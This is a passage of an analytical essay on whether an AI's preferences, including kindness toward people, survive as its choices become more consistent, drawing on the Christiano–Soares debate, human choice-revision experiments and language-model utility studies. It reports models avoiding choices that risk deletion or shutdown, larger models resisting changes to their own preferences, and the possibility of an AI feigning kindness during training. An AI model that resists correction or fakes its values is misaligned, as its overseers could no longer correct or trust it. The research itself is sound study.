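| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

Simplicity matters to the dispute because if an AI merged a thousand preferences into one without regard to whether any was kind, the chance of it having at least one kind preference would fall from 63% to 0.1%. If it made the thousand consistent and kept them all, the chance wouldn't change. The calculation also assumes that the preferences are independent. If they all came from the same source, they might all be unkind.

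Soares replied that an AI could care about people's preferences in many ways that would turn out badly for them. In the calculation, if people would welcome only one in a thousand kind preferences, the chance of getting a welcome one from a thousand preferences would fall to 0.1%. Soares wasn't sure that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend the money helping fish develop into creatures that understand friendship.

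He also thinks a small concern can lose its share of resources to a similar one that the agent finds slightly more attractive. Suppose an agent sets aside a fixed budget for water features, and a fountain costs the same as a pond but is worth 10% more to the agent. If the value of ponds and fountains simply adds up, the agent will spend the whole budget on fountains, even though it is coherent and still likes ponds. Diminishing returns ensure that water features get a share, but not that ponds do.

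Christiano answered that people who try to help others usually notice if those others hate the help, and then try something else. He thinks that respecting someone's preferences normally includes respecting their independence, which should at least rule out killing them. Soares worried about subtler failures, in which people agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would alter existing people rather than kill them.

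Another participant doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive reflection even in humans. He expected that, after enough thought, he might give no special consideration to beings alive now over others who could exist instead. Christiano doesn't believe that people would eliminate 99% of their kindness towards existing agents given time to reflect.

### Which premises concern coherence?

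| Premise | Who relies on it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will resolve conflicts among its preferences | Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares | Coherence |
| It will prefer a few broad values to many narrow ones | Ngo | Simplicity |
| It will replace useful impulses with explicit calculation | Yudkowsky and Soares | Simplicity, and whether it valued the impulses for their own sake |
| Its current preferences will guide how it changes | Yudkowsky and Soares | What it wanted at the start |
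| Most ways of caring about people turn out badly for them | Yudkowsky and Soares | What it wanted at the start |
| It will have many varied preferences, at least one of them kind | Christiano | What it wanted at the start, and the absence of a strong pressure to simplify |

Only the first premise is about coherence, and Christiano could accept it without giving up his conclusion. Neither side disputes that an AI's current preferences would guide its reflection. They disagree mainly about whether an AI would start out caring about people in the right way, which depends on how developers train it.

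Language models learn from human writing, and developers also train them to be helpful. Christiano counts this training as a reason to expect some kindness. But it could produce an AI that acts kindly only because kindness earns rewards, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that AI to stop once kindness no longer earned them. An AI that was actually kind might behave the same way during training.

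A more recent proposal takes vegans and animal welfare activists as a model. They have plenty of preferences that aren't about animals, but many of them go to some trouble to satisfy these without harming animals. The text that language models learn from already records their attitudes. The proposal would let models openly want things for themselves, while training them to pursue those things without harming people. A model that restrained itself only out of shame might stop doing so once it had thought the matter through or become too powerful to answer to anyone. One critic replied that an AI on its way to superintelligence might rebuild its concepts several times, and doubted that its initial human-like values would survive.

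## What do people and language models do as their choices become more consistent?

Arguments about which preferences an AI would keep on reflection often draw on what people do. A few experimenters have shown people their own inconsistent choices and recorded what they changed. Other researchers have measured how consistent language models' choices are and how consistency varies with model size.

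### Dropping the choice or dropping the rule

Leonard Savage once reversed one of his own preferences between gambles and described this as correcting an error. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They had people choose between gambles based on the Allais paradox and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds, and then gave them arguments for and against their choices. Few people revised their choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck report in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022).

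Nielsen and Rehbeck's own experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who played for real money. Before choosing between gambles, participants decided whether to let the computer apply certain rules to their choices. Under Transitivity, for example, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her. She could also decline the rule and make that last choice herself. The rules covered six axioms, and 83% of participants accepted Transitivity, the same share as accepted Independence. To check that people weren't simply accepting every rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one. Only 11% accepted the opposite of Transitivity, which would choose C over A.

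Participants then faced 33 choices between lotteries, similar to ones that had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Of those who accepted Transitivity, 43% broke it at least once, and 75% of those who accepted Independence broke that axiom.

In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

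| Rule | Violations | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposites of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Pettigrew denied that higher-order preferences have special authority. A wish to follow a rule is one such preference, and participants were free to give it up. When they resolved a conflict by changing only the rule or only their choices, they kept the rule 79% of the time. They kept the opposite rules 36% of the time in such cases, so some of the revisions may have come from a general liking for rules.

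The results for Independence are closer to those of Slovic and Tversky, whose gambles tested that axiom and the related sure-thing principle. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with Independence, they kept their original choices in 63% of cases, either by dropping the rule or by leaving the conflict unresolved. In a shorter online version with 500 people, which focused on Independence, participants kept their choices in 64% of cases.

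The online participants also took a test of how well people resist tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the rule (36% versus 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% versus 30%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that more reflective people are more willing to change their choices to satisfy Independence.

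People who left a conflict alone may have been tired rather than content with it. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to luck. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

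### Ranking retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. The figures below are for the 237 who repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. The students compared every pair of five investment plans, some riskier than others, in three formats: as a path through a decision tree, as a lottery with several stages and as a lottery with one stage. Their choices could form a cycle in any of the three formats.

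Before the students chose, they read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Just over half said they could imagine feeling that way. Their answers were almost unrelated to the number of cycles in their own choices.

When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program displayed the plans involved and asked her to rank them or tick a box to decline. The students ranked the plans in 431 of 591 cases, or 73%. When they declined, the most common reason was that they didn't know which plan they preferred (46%), and only 15% of the time was it that the plans seemed equally good. Some of these students may have had preferential gaps instead of firm cyclic preferences, though Benjamin and colleagues note that they may not have made enough effort to work out what they preferred.

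The students also made choices that differed between formats when the axioms required them to match. The program showed them the two choices together, with a question about whether it made sense for the choices to differ, and the students made them consistent 46% of the time. As a check, the program showed the same question about choices that already matched, and the students changed only 1.9% of these. The question alone therefore didn't cause the revisions, although seeing that two choices conflicted might have pressured the students to change them.

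By the end of the second session, the students' cycles had fallen from 38% of the possible number to 5%, and mismatches between formats had fallen from 22% to 8%. But many of the cycles had come back between sessions. The average student went from 1.1 cycles to 0.1 in the first session and started the second with 0.8. About four-fifths of the students saw different sums of money the second time, so a student who had repaired one set of choices hadn't necessarily acquired a ranking she could apply to new ones.

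One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently between two plans depending on whether they had already turned down a safe alternative. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Gustafsson assumes in his money-pump arguments that what an agent should choose depends only on the options still open to it, and these students kept violating a similar principle after repeated chances to reconsider. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for some people. About as many students became more cautious after turning down the safe alternative as became more daring, which doesn't fit Benjamin and colleagues' best guess that turning down a sure income makes people more willing to take risks.

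### Did the weaker preferences give way?

Neither experiment directly measured how strongly people held the preferences they gave up. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't analyse which lottery choices people changed, because they had picked the lotteries to produce as many violations as possible. One participant commented that the choices that conflicted with a rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all. We would expect this if people give up weak preferences first, but it is only one person's remark.

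Online participants who changed their lottery choices to satisfy Independence took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the faster group may have been strongly attached to the rule, while the slower group may have been nearly indifferent or confused. Either way, the times don't measure how strongly anyone had preferred one lottery to another.

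When students in the retirement study revised their choices, they moved on average towards the riskier plans. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has a single level of risk aversion and makes random errors. In this model, the average level of risk aversion didn't change after the revisions, but the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. If the model is right, most students had favoured the riskier plans all along, and many of the cautious choices they revised had been errors.

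If so, students replaced choices that went against their general tendency with ones that fit it. But the model can't distinguish a mistake from a second, smaller concern. Suppose a student usually accepts risk but also cares a little about never having to live on less than $50,000 a year. She might make a few cautious choices for that reason, but they would count as errors because the model has no term for a minimum income. If she then revised those choices, her estimated accuracy would rise, even though she had stopped acting on something she cared about.

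In 46% of revisions, the students said they had made a mistake at first, which fits Savage's description. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted.

If reflection revealed a ranking that each student already had, her final choices in the two sessions should have been much the same. Before any revisions, 68% of choices matched between sessions, and afterwards 72% did. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the figure rose from 73% to 78%. The students therefore moved towards similar preferences each time, but not very far. Careless answers probably explain some of the remaining differences, and path dependence could explain others, since the program asked the questions in a new random order in the second session.

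There is little other evidence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes. People also become somewhat more consistent when nobody points out a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and then had a chance to revise some of them. An index of consistency, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

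### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Language models don't tire, so researchers can ask them the same question many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt described two events and required the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, 20 times each, with ten in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each event.

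They then looked for utilities that would predict these frequencies. In their model, which comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of each event o varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(o), with variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it should choose x 99% of the time. A preference can therefore be weak because the averages are close together or because the answers vary a lot.

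No set of averages can reproduce a cycle, so the fitted utilities get at least one preference in every cycle wrong. Mazeika and colleagues measured consistency by how well the utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers favouring the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Preferences that the fitted utilities predict correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |

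(Random answers score more than 50% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.)

Larger models were more consistent on both measures and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three events, compared with about a quarter if choices were made at random. These results concern only whether preferences are complete and transitive. Coherence in the strict sense also requires a model to value lotteries by their expected utility. Larger models came closer to this too, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.

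The method can't detect preferential gaps, because a model has to answer "A" or "B". If the graduate who couldn't rank law against music had to choose, she might pick each half the time, and so might someone who was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could give them because the prompt demands them. A better test, based on the small-improvement argument, is to raise one salary slightly and see whether the model still splits its answers evenly.

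Asking each question in both orders creates a similar ambiguity. A model that always picked the first event listed would choose each event half the time, so it would appear indifferent even though it had no stable preference.

A model's choices can also conflict with its stated views. When asked directly, the models denied ranking one group's lives above another's, but their choices implied that they would trade the lives of different groups at unequal rates. A utility function fitted to the choices leaves out the denial. A researcher could instead treat the denial as the model's real view and the unequal rates as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that deciding between these interpretations requires an assumption about which behaviour reflects what the model wants.

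### Comparing different models

Developers trained the larger and smaller models separately, often on different data, so comparing their results doesn't show what happens to a preference as a single model becomes more consistent. If a small model gives a little weight to parrots' welfare and a large one gives it none, the large model may never have given it any.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other more, and they suggest this is because the models learn from overlapping data. But utilities would also become more alike if the models' answers became less noisy, so the resemblance doesn't show that unusual preferences disappear with scale. If two models have the same underlying preferences, and random errors in the estimated utilities vary as much as the preferences themselves, the correlation between the estimates will be about 0.5. If the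 variance of the errors falls to a tenth of that, the correlation rises to about 0.91, although neither model's preferences have changed.

In another test, larger models were less willing to accept large future changes to their own preferences. This fits Ngo's expectation that early human-level AIs will be conservative about their values. However, a model's answers about hypothetical changes may not predict how it would respond to real training.

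The researchers did change the preferences of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles based on United States census data, then trained the small model to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the researchers chose the new preferences, so the result doesn't show which ones the model would have kept if it had resolved its own conflicts. As with REPAIR, we also can't tell from the overall percentage which preferences changed.

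The fitted utilities also predicted only some of what this model did outside the forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer was the one with the highest utility. The small model gave the highest-utility answer 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% after it. Larger models did so more often.

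### Raising the stakes

A model can give consistent answers about parrots and property rights without responding sensibly when the stakes change. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested how models respond to changing stakes in a simple game. The model is told to maximise its points, then chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 gives the model free time. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked each question 50 times at every level of severity.

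Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions of the game, 23 showed a statistically significant link between the stakes and how often the model chose 3. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as meaningfully coherent, meaning that the model's choices shifted steadily as the stakes rose or switched sharply at some point. Another 17 showed a weak effect, and 26 showed no trade-off.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to shift gradually, and only when the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided 3 under any threat of deletion, however slight, but kept choosing 3 when the threat was shutdown. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing 3 under threat of deletion until the threat was about halfway up the scale.

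These results are less damaging to the idea of coherent preferences than they first appear. "Coherence" here means responding to stakes in an orderly way, which an agent with coherent preferences needn't do. An agent that cared only about points would choose 3 at every level, and a utility function could represent its preferences, but Mikaelson and colleagues would classify it as showing no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 chose 3 at every level in four versions of the game. The axioms also allow a model to mind deletion but not shutdown, so anyone who finds that odd is objecting to what the model values.

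The standard for a steady shift was also strict. A model failed the test if it generally chose 3 less often as the stakes rose but chose it even slightly more often at one level than at the level below. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing 3 falls by ten percentage points at each level, from 100% to 0%. With only 50 answers per level, chance alone would produce at least one increase more often than not. Some of the weak effects may therefore be steady shifts that the test missed. For example, when the penalty was a restriction on capabilities, GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 varied by 90 percentage points between levels, but the effect counted as weak because the pattern was uneven.

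Both studies tested GPT-4o. Fitted utilities predicted 92% of its preferences between events. Its choices in the game responded to the stakes in all six versions, but only weakly in five of them by Mikaelson and colleagues' standard. These results are compatible because a model could rank deletion below a loss of computing power every time someone asked, yet be inconsistent about how many points it would give up to avoid either.

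Neither study offered a model a series of trades, so neither shows whether anyone could money-pump it. In both, the model answered each question separately, so it lacked the memory of earlier trades that can help an agent avoid a loss. Even a model with few cycles might lose money if a trader found one of them.

### How to tell which preferences disappear

None of these studies reports which preferences disappear as choices become more consistent. To find out, researchers would need to measure how strong each preference is before anyone revises it. In the building example, they could find the largest fee a person would pay for each swap between Pond, Full and Cheap. They would then show the person that these preferences form a cycle, without suggesting where to break it, and list the three comparisons in random order on the screen. People who reversed one preference would reverse their weakest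 a third of the time if strength made no difference, and more often if they tended to give up weaker preferences.

Existing data might provide a rough answer. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment resolved about 27 violations of Transitivity by changing their lottery choices. With so few cases, an estimate near one-third would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study resolved 431 cycles, which would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, or somewhat more because many students contributed several cycles. That study also provides a crude measure of preference strength. The students compared each pair of plans in three formats, and a student who chose the same plan in all three probably preferred it more firmly than one who chose it in two.

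Such a study would need a control group, because people often answer differently the second time when their preference is weak, even if nothing happens in between. Someone who chooses Pond over Full 60% of the time will give different answers 48% of the time when asked twice. If she chooses it 95% of the time, her answers will differ only 9.5% of the time. A researcher who compared only her choices before and after reflection might conclude that becoming consistent had removed her weak preferences. The control group would answer the same questions twice without learning about their cycles, and the difference between the groups would be the effect of noticing the inconsistency.

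This would show what happens to weak comparisons. To learn about weak terms, researchers would also have to ask people about plans that differ only in whether they spare a pond, and check whether the price a person puts on a pond falls after she resolves the cycle in her preferences.

Language models would be easier to study than people in some respects. Researchers could save copies of one model at several points in its training and ask each copy the same questions. How often a copy gave the same answer would indicate how strong its preference was, and thousands of questions about ponds in different settings would reveal a weight too small to notice in any one answer.

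Training can change a model's preferences directly, as well as making them more consistent. To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of the same model on comparisons that never mention ponds. One copy would learn from comparisons that contain cycles, and the other from the same comparisons with the cycles removed. If the second copy became more consistent than the first and also gave ponds less weight, removing the cycles would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to try several ways of removing the cycles, since different methods reverse different preferences. If ponds lost weight under only one method, the cause would be that method rather than consistency.
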